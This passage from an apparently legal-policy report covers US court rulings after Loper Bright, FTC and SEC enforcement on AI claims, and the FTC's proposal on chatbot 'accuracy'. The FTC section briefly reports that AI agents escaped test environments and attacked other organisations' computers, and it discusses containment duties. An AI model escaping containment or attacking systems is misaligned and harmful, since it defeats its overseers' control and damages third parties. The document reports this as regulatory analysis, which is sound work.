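The overall rate differs greatly between kinds of agency action. Craig (2025), in *The Impact of Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, studied the first six months after the ruling. Her federal sample includes all 111 appeals court decisions that cited *Loper Bright* and the 121 district court decisions that the legal database Westlaw classified as seriously engaging with it. She left out about 150 district court decisions that only mentioned the case.

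In direct challenges to new rules, courts fully upheld the rule in 6 decisions and blocked it, struck it down or sent it back in 31 (84 percent). Agency orders, which include permits and enforcement decisions, survived in 54 cases (71 percent) and failed at least partly in 22. Courts were also much more likely to ask whether the agency had any authority to act when they reviewed new rules (18 times) than when they reviewed orders (5 times). Craig finds this unsurprising, because orders usually apply a statute day to day, while rules are more likely to take it in a new direction.

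The 84 percent figure overstates the effect of *Loper Bright*. Craig counted decisions, and many decisions can concern one rule. Seven of the 31 involved two related rules from 2024 that extended bans on sex discrimination to gender identity, and three more involved a single Labor Department rule on farmworkers. Sixteen of the 31 were temporary orders. Courts rejected some rules because the agency had reasoned poorly, and Goodwin and Holm would not count those cases as losses on the statute. Craig thinks courts would have overturned many of these rules under Chevron too.

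The cases Craig discusses on the National Do Not Call Registry suggest that the age of an agency's reading matters a great deal. A 1991 law protects "residential telephone subscribers" from unwanted sales calls. In 2003 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone services, decided to presume that mobile phone users who joined the registry were residential subscribers. After *Loper Bright*, telemarketers argued that the phrase did not cover mobile phones. Federal courts in New York, California and Ohio all rejected the argument, and the first two stressed how long the FCC's position had stood. Craig doubts that courts would have accepted the same reading so readily in a 2024 rule. She warns that if courts keep favouring old readings over new ones, agencies may all but lose the ability to use old statutes against new problems.

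In 2024 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relied on a broad statutory definition of "device" to issue a rule classifying diagnostic tests as medical devices when a single laboratory designs, makes and uses them. A federal judge in Texas struck down the rule nationwide in 2025. Gluck and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare Law in the First Year After Loper Bright*, think a court might well have upheld it under Chevron. An agency that applied an old definition to AI products would face the same kind of challenge.

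That case was an exception in health law, though. Gluck and colleagues searched court opinions and filings from the first year after *Loper Bright* and found more than 4,000 citations to it, only a few hundred of them in litigation involving a federal health agency. Most courts that cited the decision mentioned it in passing or said it made no difference. When opponents reopened questions that agencies had won under Chevron, such as whether federally funded clinics must offer abortion referrals, judges mostly followed the earlier decisions or decided on other grounds. Gluck and colleagues suggest that the change was gradual because some lower courts had already begun to move away from Chevron.

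### Why the win rates mislead

Win rates cover only the disputes that reach court. The Institute for Policy Integrity (2024), a research centre at New York University, collected all 1,870 major rules issued from 1996 through 2023 and found that most never faced a court challenge. The loss of deference could change how many are challenged. Suppose companies sued over 100 rules under Chevron and agencies won 70 cases. If companies sued over 200 rules without Chevron and agencies won 140, the win rate would still be 70 percent, but courts would have struck down 60 rules instead of 30.

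Agencies also adjust what they propose. Christopher Walker, Barnett's co-author, surveyed 128 officials who draft federal rules. He reports in Law & Liberty's *Do Judicial Deference Doctrines Actually Matter?* that they indicated their agencies read statutes more aggressively when they expect Chevron deference. If agencies have grown more cautious since 2024, they could win as often as before while regulating less, and counting court decisions would not reveal the change.

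Stiglitz (2026), in *Deference Realities*, addressed these problems with far more data. Legal experts coded a sample of cases by hand, and he trained language models on their work to classify outcomes in about 500,000 published federal decisions going back to 1875. Agencies did not consistently win more often after courts moved towards deference following 1937, or after Chevron in 1984, in either the Supreme Court or the appeals courts. Stiglitz also recalculated the results under best-case and worst-case assumptions about how the mix of cases had shifted, but he concedes that part of the problem may have no solution.

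Stiglitz argues that judges are too busy to work through most cases from scratch, so they tend to accept the agency's view whatever the official standard. When they care strongly about a case, they can reach the result they want under any standard. This is compatible with Barnett and Walker's finding that agencies had a 25-point advantage when courts applied *Chevron*, because judges who already liked an agency's reading may have been more willing to do so. However, Stiglitz is describing the past, and the effect of *Loper Bright* might be different. The Institute for Policy Integrity reports that presidents' win rates on major rules had generally been falling since the Clinton administration, so some of the recent decline may have nothing to do with the end of deference.

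The change of administration in January 2025 distorts the figures further. The new leaders of the health department withdrew an appeal defending its gender identity rule, and the FDA did not appeal the decision on laboratory tests, so both rules were lost without an appeals court deciding what the statute meant. People who want to keep a regulation that the administration is repealing now often sue the government. If a judge rejects the legal reading behind the repeal, the agency loses and the regulation survives. An agency loss in 2026 may therefore mean more regulation, whereas in 2024 it usually meant less.

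### How agencies write rules now

The end of Chevron has changed how agencies write rules. King (2025) reports in *Chevron's demise could snarl Trump environmental agenda* that agencies now begin their proposals by arguing that their reading of the statute is the best one. For example, the Interior Department proposed to end the automatic protection of threatened species, saying it did not match the "single, best meaning" of the Endangered Species Act.

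Some agency lawyers evidently expected the Supreme Court to overturn Chevron. When the FDA published its rule on laboratory tests in May 2024, more than seven weeks before the Court's decision, it already based the rule on the "best reading" of the statute. A judge still struck down the rule, disagreeing about which reading was best.

Deregulatory rules must also rest on the best reading of the statute. In 2025 two federal wildlife agencies proposed to abandon a definition of "harm" to endangered species that the Supreme Court had upheld under *Chevron* in 1995. They argued that the Court had found the definition reasonable, whereas *Loper Bright* required the best one. Max Sarinsky of the Institute for Policy Integrity called this "totally wrong", because Chief Justice Roberts had said that decisions made under *Chevron* remain good law. The administration has since made a similar argument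 in a final rule. Mulvey considers it unsettled whether an old decision protects only the particular agency action or also the interpretation behind it. The answer will affect how many previously upheld interpretations AI companies can challenge again.

Agencies told Congress much less about how they were adapting. In July 2024 a group of 20 Republican senators wrote to 101 agencies, asking whether they had reviewed the rules, enforcement actions and in-house cases that *Loper Bright* might affect. Schmitt (2025), the group's chairman, wrote in *The Post-Chevron Working Group Report* that 20 agencies never replied and 27 did little more than refer the senators to the Federal Register, where the government publishes its rules. He concluded that no agency had prepared adequately and that many were hostile.

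The report gives only Schmitt's views, and there are more innocent explanations. An agency that listed its vulnerable rules would have shown its opponents which ones to challenge. The Department of Veterans Affairs said it had not attempted the review because it decides more than a million benefit claims a year and had issued several hundred rules.

Other agencies replied that they had little to change. Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, wrote in October 2024 that the commission had not relied on Chevron in any rule or enforcement action since January 2021. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission said much the same about its recent rules. Khan's reply is good evidence that the FTC, one of the agencies most likely to act on AI, lost little when Chevron fell. The FTC's rules could still lose in court, though, and six weeks before Khan wrote, a Texas court had set aside its ban on non-compete clauses,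 which stop workers from joining a rival employer.

### What the Supreme Court has done since

The Supreme Court extended the change in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025). The Hobbs Act allows only appeals courts to review certain orders of the FCC and a few other agencies, and gives challengers 60 days to sue. Some lower courts had concluded that a trial judge in a private lawsuit must follow such an order, even if the judge thinks it is wrong.

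The plaintiff, a chiropractic practice, had sued the drug distributor McKesson over unsolicited advertising faxes. While the case was pending, the FCC decided that the law did not cover faxes received through an online service. The trial judge followed the FCC and broke up the class action. The Supreme Court held, six to three, that the judge should have interpreted the statute independently, with appropriate respect for the agency's view. The loss of agency power helped the plaintiff in this case, because the FCC's reading had favoured the company.

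*McLaughlin* directly affects one existing AI measure. In February 2024 the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the same 1991 telephone law, so callers who use them generally need the recipient's consent. A trial judge hearing a lawsuit over such calls may now disagree. A month after *McLaughlin*, a federal judge in Illinois disagreed with the FCC about text messages, holding that they are not "telephone calls" under the Do Not Call provisions.

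*Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) limits how much agencies lost when Chevron deference ended. The federal railway regulator had approved an 88-mile line to carry crude oil out of Utah, after an environmental review of more than 3,600 pages. The appeals court in Washington found the review inadequate because it had not fully examined the extra drilling and refining the line might cause. The Supreme Court reversed without dissent, and Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that judges owe substantial deference to an agency's choices about what to study and in how much detail. Choosing which dangers an AI developer must test for is a similar judgment. An agency with clear authority to set testing standards could therefore rely on *Seven County*, although the statute in that case only requires agencies to study the effects of their decisions.

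In *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), the Court also upheld a new application of an old statute, voting seven to two for a 2022 rule that treated some kits of gun parts as firearms under a 1968 law. This is the best counterexample to Craig's warning. The Court interpreted the statute itself, so the agency won without deference.

In several other cases the Justices interpreted a statute themselves and then cited the agency's longstanding view as confirmation. Gluck calls this "shadow Skidmore" because the Court never mentions Skidmore by name. Mulvey believes the Justices credit an agency's view only when it helps show what the statute originally meant. Either way, the practice would give little support to an agency's new position on AI.

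### The missing test for AI

No court appears to have decided a challenge to an AI-specific federal rule under the new standard. None of the decisions discussed in these studies concerns one, and there have been few such rules to challenge. The most ambitious was the Commerce Department's January 2025 rule on worldwide exports of advanced AI chips and the weights of the most capable models. The department abandoned it that May, days before companies had to comply. It would have been a poor test of the new standard anyway, because the export control statute exempts such rules from the part of the Administrative Procedure Act that *Loper Bright* is based on.

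The evidence for AI is therefore indirect. Courts have left most agency decisions in place, but they have often rejected new rules that use an old statute in a new way, as an AI safety rule usually would unless Congress passed a new law. A better count would include only rules that apply older statutes to new technology, count each rule once, follow every case to a final judgment and leave out rules that the government stopped defending. If agencies won about 70 percent of those cases, the end of Chevron would have given judges much less power over AI rules than Craig's figures suggest.

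## The FTC: rules made one enforcement case at a time

The FTC has applied an old statute to AI more often than any other federal agency, almost always by bringing cases against individual companies. It relies mainly on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices. The ban covers most businesses, except for a few kinds, such as banks, that have their own regulators. Only the FTC can enforce it, so if a chatbot harms a child, the family cannot sue under Section 5 and has to rely on state law.

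### The two tests

The FTC's 1983 policy statement sets out three elements of deception, which the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research group wary of heavy regulation, reviews in comments to the agency. First, the company must make a claim, leave something out or do something that is likely to mislead. Second, the FTC judges this from the viewpoint of a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances. Third, the claim, omission or practice must be material, meaning that it is likely to affect what people buy or how they use it. The FTC does not have to prove that the company intended to mislead. A company also needs reasonable evidence for a factual claim when it makes the claim, so advertising an untested product as reliable can be deceptive in itself.

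A practice can be unfair even if the company has made no claim. Under a test that Congress added to the FTC Act in 1994, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

Suppose a company sells a homework chatbot that sometimes encourages depressed teenagers to hurt themselves. If the company advertised it as safe for children, the FTC could call the advertisement deceptive, since parents would reasonably believe the claim and care whether it was true. If the company said nothing about safety, the FTC would have to argue unfairness. It would point to the injuries, argue that parents could not have known about the danger, and weigh the injuries against the cost of a better safeguard and whatever users would lose by it. An unfairness case is harder to prove,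 but it comes much closer to a safety duty because the company can't escape it by rewriting its advertisements.

### How one company's settlement guides the others

An FTC case usually begins with a confidential investigation, in which staff can send a civil investigative demand, a legal order to hand over documents and answer questions. If a majority of the commissioners have reason to believe the company broke the law, they can issue a complaint. The company can then contest the case before an administrative law judge, or in federal court if the FTC chooses to sue there.

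Most companies settle instead. The FTC publishes the complaint together with a proposed consent order, takes public comments for 30 days and then makes the order final. The company usually neither admits nor denies the allegations. The order often lasts 20 years, and each violation can bring a penalty of more than $50,000. Facebook agreed to a privacy order in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle charges that it had violated the order.

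Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog, two privacy scholars, described the wider effect in a 2014 article, *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy*. The FTC had been bringing privacy cases since the late 1990s, but nearly all of them had settled, so there was no meaningful body of court decisions. Companies instead looked to the settlements to decide how to handle personal data, and their lawyers read each new complaint much as they would a judgment, to see which practices the agency objected to and what it demanded. Solove and Hartzog argued that the settlements worked in practice like common law, the law that judges build up case by case. They also found that the FTC had moved beyond enforcing companies' own promises towards general standards, such as reasonable data security, that applied whatever a company had promised.

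The FTC's settlements are the best evidence that enforcement can produce general rules. But they influence other companies only because those companies fear being next, and the law does not treat settlements as precedent. The FTC can seek penalties from a company that knowingly does what the agency has already condemned in a case against someone else. Congress excluded consent orders from this power, so the earlier case must have ended in a contested decision.

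### Limits from the courts

Three court decisions largely define how far the FTC can take this approach. The first, in 2015, went in its favour. Hackers had broken into the Wyndham hotel group's computers three times in 2008 and 2009 and stolen the payment card details of more than 600,000 customers. The FTC sued in federal court, arguing that Wyndham's weak security was unfair. The federal appeals court in Philadelphia refused to dismiss the case, holding that unfairness can cover poor cybersecurity and that a company may be liable for foreseeable harm even if criminals cause it directly.

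Wyndham had argued that the FTC never told companies what security it required. The court answered that Wyndham was entitled only to fair notice of what the statute might mean, and certainly had it after the second break-in. But the judges agreed that consent orders were "of little use" to a company trying to work out its specific obligations, and found the FTC's complaints and business guidebook more helpful. This somewhat weakens Solove and Hartzog's analogy.

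The court also said that companies can demand much clearer notice when an agency asks judges to defer to its own interpretation. Since *Loper Bright*, judges interpret statutes themselves, so companies may no longer be able to make that demand. If the Philadelphia court's reasoning holds up, the end of Chevron slightly helps the FTC in enforcement cases.

The second decision concerned LabMD, a medical laboratory whose billing manager had installed file-sharing software and exposed a file with data on 9,300 patients. The FTC ordered the company to set up a "reasonably designed" security program. In 2018 the federal appeals court in Atlanta assumed that LabMD's conduct had been unfair but threw out the order for not telling the company what to do or to stop doing. An order requiring a chatbot company to make its product "reasonably safe" would probably fail for the same reason, but one that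 listed the tests to run might survive. The decision pushes the FTC to write more precise safety duties, though each order binds only one company.

In the third decision, *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court held unanimously that the part of the FTC Act that allows the agency to seek injunctions does not let it make companies return money. A lower court had used that part of the Act to order a payday lender to pay about $1.27 billion. To recover money, the FTC now generally has to win an in-house case and then go to court, or show that the company broke a specific rule. Section 5 itself carries no fine for a first violation, so a company that is the first to do something dangerous with AI risks an order to stop, and often little else.

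### Why the FTC seldom writes consumer rules

*AMG* gave the FTC a strong reason to write rules, since a company that knowingly breaks one can face penalties for a first offence. But writing them is unusually hard for the FTC. A 1975 law requires it to show that a deceptive or unfair practice is widespread, give Congress advance notice, and hold hearings where people can cross-examine witnesses on disputed facts. Jeffrey Lubbers, an administrative law scholar, calculated that rules made under these procedures took more than five years on average.

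A past political backlash also makes it harder for the FTC to write rules. In 1978 the agency proposed limiting television advertisements for sugary foods during children's programs. The *Washington Post* said the plan would turn the agency into a "great national nanny", as Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) recalls, and Congress cut back the agency's powers. A 1980 law added more steps to its rulemaking process. In 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the FTC's rule on making subscriptions easier to cancel because the agency had skipped one of these steps, a preliminary analysis of costs and benefits.

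The FTC's consumer rules might do better in court than its reluctance to write them suggests. The 1975 law lets it issue rules that "define with specificity" which practices are unfair or deceptive, which looks like the kind of express delegation that survived *Loper Bright*. A rule could, for example, define it as unfair to release a companion chatbot to children without testing it for self-harm risks. The rule would have to satisfy the 1994 test for unfairness, and the FTC would need evidence that the practice was common. If the FTC met both requirements, a judge would owe the definition much more respect than an interpretation the agency announced in a lawsuit. Nothing suggests that the current commissioners plan such a rule.

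### The AI cases

According to *Deceptive AI Policy Statement* (2026), a letter from the technology think tank TechFreedom, the FTC's website listed only 13 consumer protection cases involving AI in March 2026. None appeared to have ended in a decision on the merits by a court, the commissioners or an administrative law judge. The table shows the main cases, including one from August 2026.

| Company and year | What the FTC alleged | Outcome |
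|---|---|---|
| Rite Aid, 2023 | Its stores used facial recognition that wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, without proper testing or monitoring | Five-year ban on using the technology, with strict controls on any later use |
| DoNotPay, 2024 | It sold a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human one | $193,000 and a ban on unsupported claims |
| Evolv, 2024 | It exaggerated how well its AI scanners detected weapons, including in schools | Ban on unsupported claims, and some schools could cancel their contracts |
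| IntelliVision, 2024 | It called its facial recognition free of racial and gender bias without adequate evidence | Ban on such misrepresentations |
| Rytr, 2024 | It supplied a tool that could mass-produce fake reviews | Ban on selling review generators, which the FTC set aside in 2025 |
| Workado, 2025 | It claimed 98 percent accuracy for a detector of AI-written text | Ban on unsupported claims, and notices to customers |
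| Air AI, 2025 | It made false claims about what buyers of its conversational AI could earn | Lawsuit in a federal court in Arizona |
| Cox Media Group and two other firms, 2026 | They deceived customers about an AI marketing service called "Active Listening" | $930,000 in total |

DoNotPay and Rytr were two of five cases that the FTC announced together in September 2024 as Operation AI Comply. The other three concerned schemes that promised easy income from online shops supposedly run with the help of AI. All but the Rytr case fit the traditional idea of deception.

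The FTC's case against Workado shows how the evidence requirement works. The company said its detector was 98 percent accurate at telling whether a person or an AI had written a text. The FTC alleged that Workado had trained the tool only on academic writing, and that independent tests found it 53 percent accurate on general text. The order requires the company to have reliable evidence before it makes such claims again. It does not set a minimum accuracy, so Workado could sell the same detector if it described it honestly.

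The same is true of Evolv, where the stakes were much higher. The FTC's complaint mentioned a school where the scanner missed a seven-inch knife that a student then used in a stabbing. Better evidence for the company's claims might have led the school to choose other protection, so a duty to advertise honestly can prevent injuries. But it works by informing the buyer, and it protects nobody when the buyer doesn't mind the risk or the company makes no claim.

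These deception cases are uncontroversial. Sayyed (2026), in comments published by TechFreedom, says the actions against DoNotPay, IntelliVision, Evolv and Workado are consistent with decades of FTC practice. The FTC's current leadership finished the Workado case and has brought others like it. The FTC (2026) announced the final orders against Cox Media Group and the two other firms in August.

The two cases that went beyond advertising have had much less lasting effect. The Rite Aid order came closest to imposing a full safety duty, because the FTC used its unfairness authority to challenge how the company tested and ran an AI system. But Rite Aid closed its last stores in 2025, so the order is now only an example for other companies.

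Rytr's AI writing assistant had a feature for generating customer reviews. The FTC alleged that the feature invented specific details users had not supplied, and that some subscribers had produced tens of thousands of reviews. Commissioners approved the settlement by three votes to two. Andrew Ferguson, one of the dissenters, argued that unfairness requires proof of substantial injury that consumers can't avoid. *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan's opinion piece for an association of privacy professionals, recounts that Ferguson also objected to punishing a developer because other people might misuse a general-purpose tool. Ferguson became chairman in January 2025, and that December the FTC set the order aside. It concluded that the complaint had not met the requirements of Section 5 and that the order burdened AI innovation. Rytr had not requested this, and the FTC appears to have set aside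 an order without a request only once or twice before in the past two decades, according to Mondaq's *The FTC Enters New Chapter in Its Approach to Artificial Intelligence*.

In early 2025, a lawyer who treated the Rytr order as informal law would have told clients not to sell review generators. By the end of the year that advice was out of date, although no court had ruled and Congress had not changed the law. A court judgment against Rytr would have been much harder to undo. Rytr was a small company with a marginal product, but the reasoning for undoing the order also applies to larger companies. If a developer is not liable for supplying a tool that others use to deceive people, Section 5 does little about AI that helps users commit fraud or build malware, unless the developer has lied about its safeguards.

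### Questions for the chatbot companies

The FTC has a separate power to demand information from companies for a study, without accusing them of anything. In September 2025 it used this power to ask Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and X.AI how their companion chatbots affect children and what the companies do to protect them. Its questions covered how the companies test for harm before and after release, how they enforce age limits and how they make money from keeping users engaged.

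Commissioner Melissa Holyoak, who had urged the agency to do such a study, cited reports that employees had warned some companies they were doing too little to protect young users. *Statement of Commissioner Mark R. Meador* (Meador, 2025) describes the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had discussed suicide at length with ChatGPT. Meador wrote that the study had no specific law enforcement purpose, but that chatbots are "products like any other" and the FTC should act if later investigations found violations.

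The FTC appears not to have published a report or filed a complaint against any of the seven over children's safety so far. This is not unusual. The FTC sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and reported on them in September 2024. The orders may still have had some effect, because a company that has to describe its tests to a regulator has a reason to run some. Families and state attorneys general sued without waiting for the results.

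A second inquiry is more clearly about enforcement. On September 30, 2026, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over dangers to consumers (Associated Press, *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers*, 2026). It had opened the investigation that summer (CBS News, *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*, 2026). The investigation also covers METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and the FTC expected to demand information within weeks (Capelouto and Gold, *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that AI agents, programs that act on their own over many steps, had escaped from test environments and attacked other organisations' computers. Zweifel-Keegan says the inquiry reportedly concerns the companies'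 controls on agents, their handling of consumer data and these escapes.

Five days earlier, Ferguson had rejected the idea that a company could blame its agents. "If someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it," he said, nobody would ask what to do about the tool. He also said that audit trails, the records of what an agent did and on whose instructions, show what really happened. Zweifel-Keegan concludes that his remarks create a de facto federal standard, under which companies will need detailed logs to defend themselves. That is a lot to infer from a chairman's remarks at a conference. A prudent company might well keep such logs, but the FTC has not yet accused anyone of breaking the law by not keeping them.

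### The proposal on steering chatbots

The FTC's most ambitious statement about AI is a proposal to apply the ban on deception to how companies train their systems, as well as to what they say about them. A December 2025 executive order on state AI laws directed the agency to explain how Section 5 applies to AI models. In July 2026 the FTC (2026) voted 2–0 to ask for comments on the proposed policy statement, which concerns what the agency calls the suppression of accuracy.

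The argument is that AI companies tell the public, openly or by implication, that their systems try to give accurate and useful answers, and consumers reasonably believe them. A company that secretly steers the answers towards some other goal, such as an ideological one, therefore misleads those consumers. Inside Privacy (2026), a blog by the law firm Covington, explains that the proposal generally does not cover hallucinations, the false answers that models give because of technical limitations. A company could avoid liability by clearly disclosing its aims, but a line in the terms of service would not be enough.

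The FTC named Colorado's AI law as a possible cause of such steering. The law can make a developer liable when customers use its system with discriminatory results, so the developer may adjust the system's answers to avoid liability. This may be deceptive even if the company is trying to obey a state law, according to the FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The agency added that federal law displaces conflicting state laws. *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* (Rozen and Godoy, 2026) explains that training a chatbot to avoid discriminatory answers could therefore break Section 5.

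Groups that usually disagree with one another objected to the proposal. Three advocacy groups, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), asked the FTC to withdraw it. They argue that a chatbot has no neutral version from which a company could depart. After a model has learned patterns from text, developers must train it to answer questions and follow instructions, and every step involves choices about which answers are better. The groups say that an agency deciding which of those choices distort the truth would be regulating speech, which the First Amendment forbids. They ask readers to imagine the same policy applied to newspapers, and they warn that a future commission could use it against chatbots' answers about vaccines or climate science.

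On deception, the groups argue that a company could comply in the FTC's earlier AI cases by dropping a false claim, but that under the proposal it would have to either rebuild its product to match the FTC's idea of what it had promised or publish a disclaimer about its own ideology. They point out that the FTC cited no survey or complaint data on what consumers expect. The FTC's footnotes quote xAI advertising its chatbot Grok as "truth-seeking" and Anthropic advertising Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure", which suggests that companies openly offer different things.

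ICLE agrees with the FTC that a patchwork of state AI laws could harm consumers, but thinks the agency may have no case under its own test because the large developers don't promise accurate answers. OpenAI tells users that accuracy "will never reach 100%", and Anthropic warns that answers may be wrong even when they look right. This argument is only partly convincing, because a warning about mistakes does not tell users about deliberate steering. ICLE argues more convincingly that the proposal gives companies little idea of what would count as a violation. It also knows of no state AI law that makes it impossible to comply with the FTC Act.

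R Street Institute's *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026) also supports the FTC's concern about the states, citing more than 1,800 pending AI bills across the country. It calls for Congress to set national rules and objects to the FTC policing what algorithms output.

The proposal was apparently still not final in early December 2026. Even a final version would be guidance, to which a judge would give only Skidmore weight. The public comment period helps the FTC. TechFreedom cites a 2010 decision in which a federal appeals court gave FTC interpretations "a reasonably high degree of deference", partly because the agency had taken comments when it didn't have to. Most other factors count against it. The theory is new, the evidence about consumers is thin, and an executive order rather than the agency's own casework prompted the proposal. The FTC's older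 statements on deception and unfairness summarised existing decisions, but TechFreedom notes that no AI cases have been decided. The FTC would have to sue a developer and persuade a judge without such precedents.

The proposal could make AI models less safe. Developers deliberately steer their models when they train them to refuse requests for weapons instructions or to respond carefully to suicidal users. Most say so publicly, and many advertise it, so a deception claim against them would be weak. But a developer that had to either prominently disclose a little-publicized safeguard or drop it might drop it, particularly if a commissioner could call it ideological.

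### A commission under the President's control

Congress designed the FTC to resist this kind of political direction. The law provided for five commissioners, no more than three from one party, and let the President remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Supreme Court upheld that protection in 1935, in a case about the FTC. In March 2025 President Trump fired the two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without claiming any of those grounds. Slaughter sued, and in June 2026 the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* in the President's favour, so he can now remove commissioners who do not follow his priorities.

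The commissioners decide whether to open an investigation, file a complaint, accept a settlement or withdraw an old order, and they now do so knowing that the President can replace them. Trump had already ordered independent agencies in February 2025 to follow his and the Attorney General's interpretations of the law. Presidential control was already affecting the FTC's work on AI before the Court ruled. The FTC set aside the Rytr order after a White House plan told it to review earlier enforcement that burdened AI, and it wrote the steering proposal because an executive order required one. Ferguson said the public's comments would help produce a policy "that advances President Donald Trump’s goal" of American dominance in AI.

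Without minority-party commissioners, the FTC also loses a check on its decisions. When only two commissioners remained, both Republicans, TechFreedom noted that dissents make an agency test its reasoning and show courts where it may have gone wrong. Ferguson's dissent in the Rytr case, for example, became the basis for reversing the order.

Defenders of the decision can reply that voters should be able to hold someone responsible for what the FTC does. Presidential control could also strengthen enforcement if a President wanted strong AI safety cases. But it will make the FTC's informal law less stable. Solove and Hartzog's account depends on companies expecting the agency to keep objecting to the same practices, as it did on privacy under presidents of both parties. An AI developer planning a product for the next five years now has good reason to expect different priorities after the next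 election.

### Duties beyond honest advertising

The FTC's record firmly supports a duty to have evidence for claims about AI, including claims about safety. This duty could matter more as developers publish more safety commitments. Zweifel-Keegan expects the agency to police the promises developers made at the White House in September 2026, and breaking one could count as deception. The FTC would have to show that the promise mattered to consumers, which is easier for a promise about a children's chatbot than for one about internal controls. Companies can also reduce this risk by promising less.

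The court decision in *Wyndham* supports a duty to take reasonable security precautions, which could extend to AI agents. A company whose agent escapes a badly secured test environment is in some ways like one whose weak security lets hackers in. The people harmed cannot avoid the injury, because they never chose to use the product, and better containment may cost little compared with the damage. The FTC would still have to show substantial injury to consumers, which could be difficult if the agent only damaged another company's systems. The current investigation may test whether the duty extends this far, and a ruling in a contested case would do more to establish a safety duty than any of the settlements so far.

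A general duty to test AI products before release has much weaker support. The main example, the Rite Aid order, came from a settlement. Chatbot cases face a further objection from ICLE, which argues that an unfairness case over inaccurate or misleading answers would treat speech itself as the injury and so raise a First Amendment problem. That argument is weaker when a chatbot encourages a particular child to commit suicide than when it gives a biased account of history, but the FTC has not yet had to answer it in court.

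Section 5 is least suited to unlikely but enormous dangers, such as a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. The unfairness test covers practices that are "likely to cause" injury, so in principle the FTC can act before anyone is hurt. But when the Atlanta court put the LabMD order on hold in 2016, it doubted that "likely" could include something with a low probability, however serious the harm. On that reasoning, a developer could concede that its model might cause a catastrophe but argue that the FTC has no case because the chance is, say, one in a thousand.

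## The SEC and the CFTC: enforcement and friend-of-the-court briefs

Two financial regulators, the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), also apply old statutes to automated systems. The SEC polices what companies and advisers tell investors. The CFTC oversees futures and similar contracts, whose value depends on something else, such as the price of wheat. Neither agency can order a developer to make a model safe, but both have tried to make law through lawsuits. The CFTC has recently also tried to do so through friend-of-the-court briefs, in the clearest test of that tool since the end of Chevron.

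### False statements about AI

The SEC's main antifraud provision, Rule 10b-5, bans false or misleading statements in connection with buying or selling securities. The SEC must show that the statement was material, meaning a reasonable investor would consider it important, and that the speaker knew it was false or was reckless about it. Under other provisions, which cover companies offering securities and people who manage clients' money, the SEC has to show only carelessness. None of these provisions mentions AI, but they apply to any subject that matters to investors.

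| Company and year | What the SEC alleged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Delphia, 2024 | The investment adviser said its AI used clients' own data to pick investments, but it did not | $225,000 penalty |
| Global Predictions, 2024 | It falsely called itself the first regulated AI financial adviser | $175,000 penalty |
| Joonko, 2024 | The founder lied about the recruitment start-up's customers and its AI while raising at least $21 million | Lawsuit against the founder, alongside criminal charges |
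| Rimar Capital, 2024 | It raised about $3.7 million by claiming to trade with AI that it did not have | $310,000 in penalties on two individuals |
| Presto Automation, 2025 | It said its AI took drive-through orders without human help, but most orders needed it | Order to stop, with no penalty |
| Nate, 2025 | The founder raised more than $42 million for a shopping app whose "AI" was largely contract workers | Lawsuit against the founder, alongside criminal charges |
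| AI Wealth and others, 2025 | Investment clubs used supposedly AI-generated tips to lure people to fake crypto trading platforms | Lawsuit over losses of at least $14 million |

Delphia kept making its claim after SEC examiners questioned it in 2021. Nate promised to complete a purchase at any online shop with one tap, but prosecutors said the app's actual automation rate was effectively zero. Workers in the Philippines and Romania filled in the forms by hand. The SEC brought the Nate case in April 2025, under new leadership, so this kind of enforcement has continued after a change of administration.

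All of these companies exaggerated what their AI could do, and none of the cases was about whether the AI was dangerous. The same law would cover a developer that falsely told investors that outside experts had tested whether its model could help someone make biological weapons. The SEC would have to prove that the false claim mattered to investors, but not that the model was dangerous. If the developer had said nothing about testing, there would probably be no case. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that pure silence does not violate the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers misleading statements.

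The SEC's case against SolarWinds, a software company whose products Russian hackers had used to break into government networks, shows how far the agency can go beyond policing false statements. In 2024 a federal judge in New York let the SEC pursue its claim that the company had lied on its website about its security, but threw out its claim that weak cybersecurity itself violated a law on internal accounting controls. The SEC dropped the rest of the case in November 2025. Securities law therefore gives AI developers a reason to describe their safeguards honestly but little reason to adopt safeguards in the first place.

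### The withdrawn rule on predictive data analytics

In July 2023 the SEC voted 3–2 to propose a duty that went beyond honesty. The rule covered predictive data analytics, the technology that brokers and advisers use to predict or steer what investors do. For example, a trading app might learn which notifications make a customer trade more often, and more trading benefits the broker but may cost the customer money. The rule would have required firms to look for such conflicts of interest and eliminate them or neutralise their effect, not just disclose them to customers.

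The proposal defined the technology so broadly that critics thought it covered ordinary spreadsheets. In June 2025 the SEC withdrew it along with 13 other proposals from the previous administration.

The end of Chevron did not clearly threaten this rule. A 2010 law lets the SEC restrict conflicts of interest that it "deems contrary to the public interest", which looks like an express delegation. Three weeks before *Loper Bright*, a federal appeals court struck down SEC rules on private funds, partly because this power covers only dealings with retail customers. A rule limited to ordinary users of trading apps might well have survived. After its leadership changed, the SEC dropped the proposal before any court could consider it.

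### Briefs in other people's lawsuits

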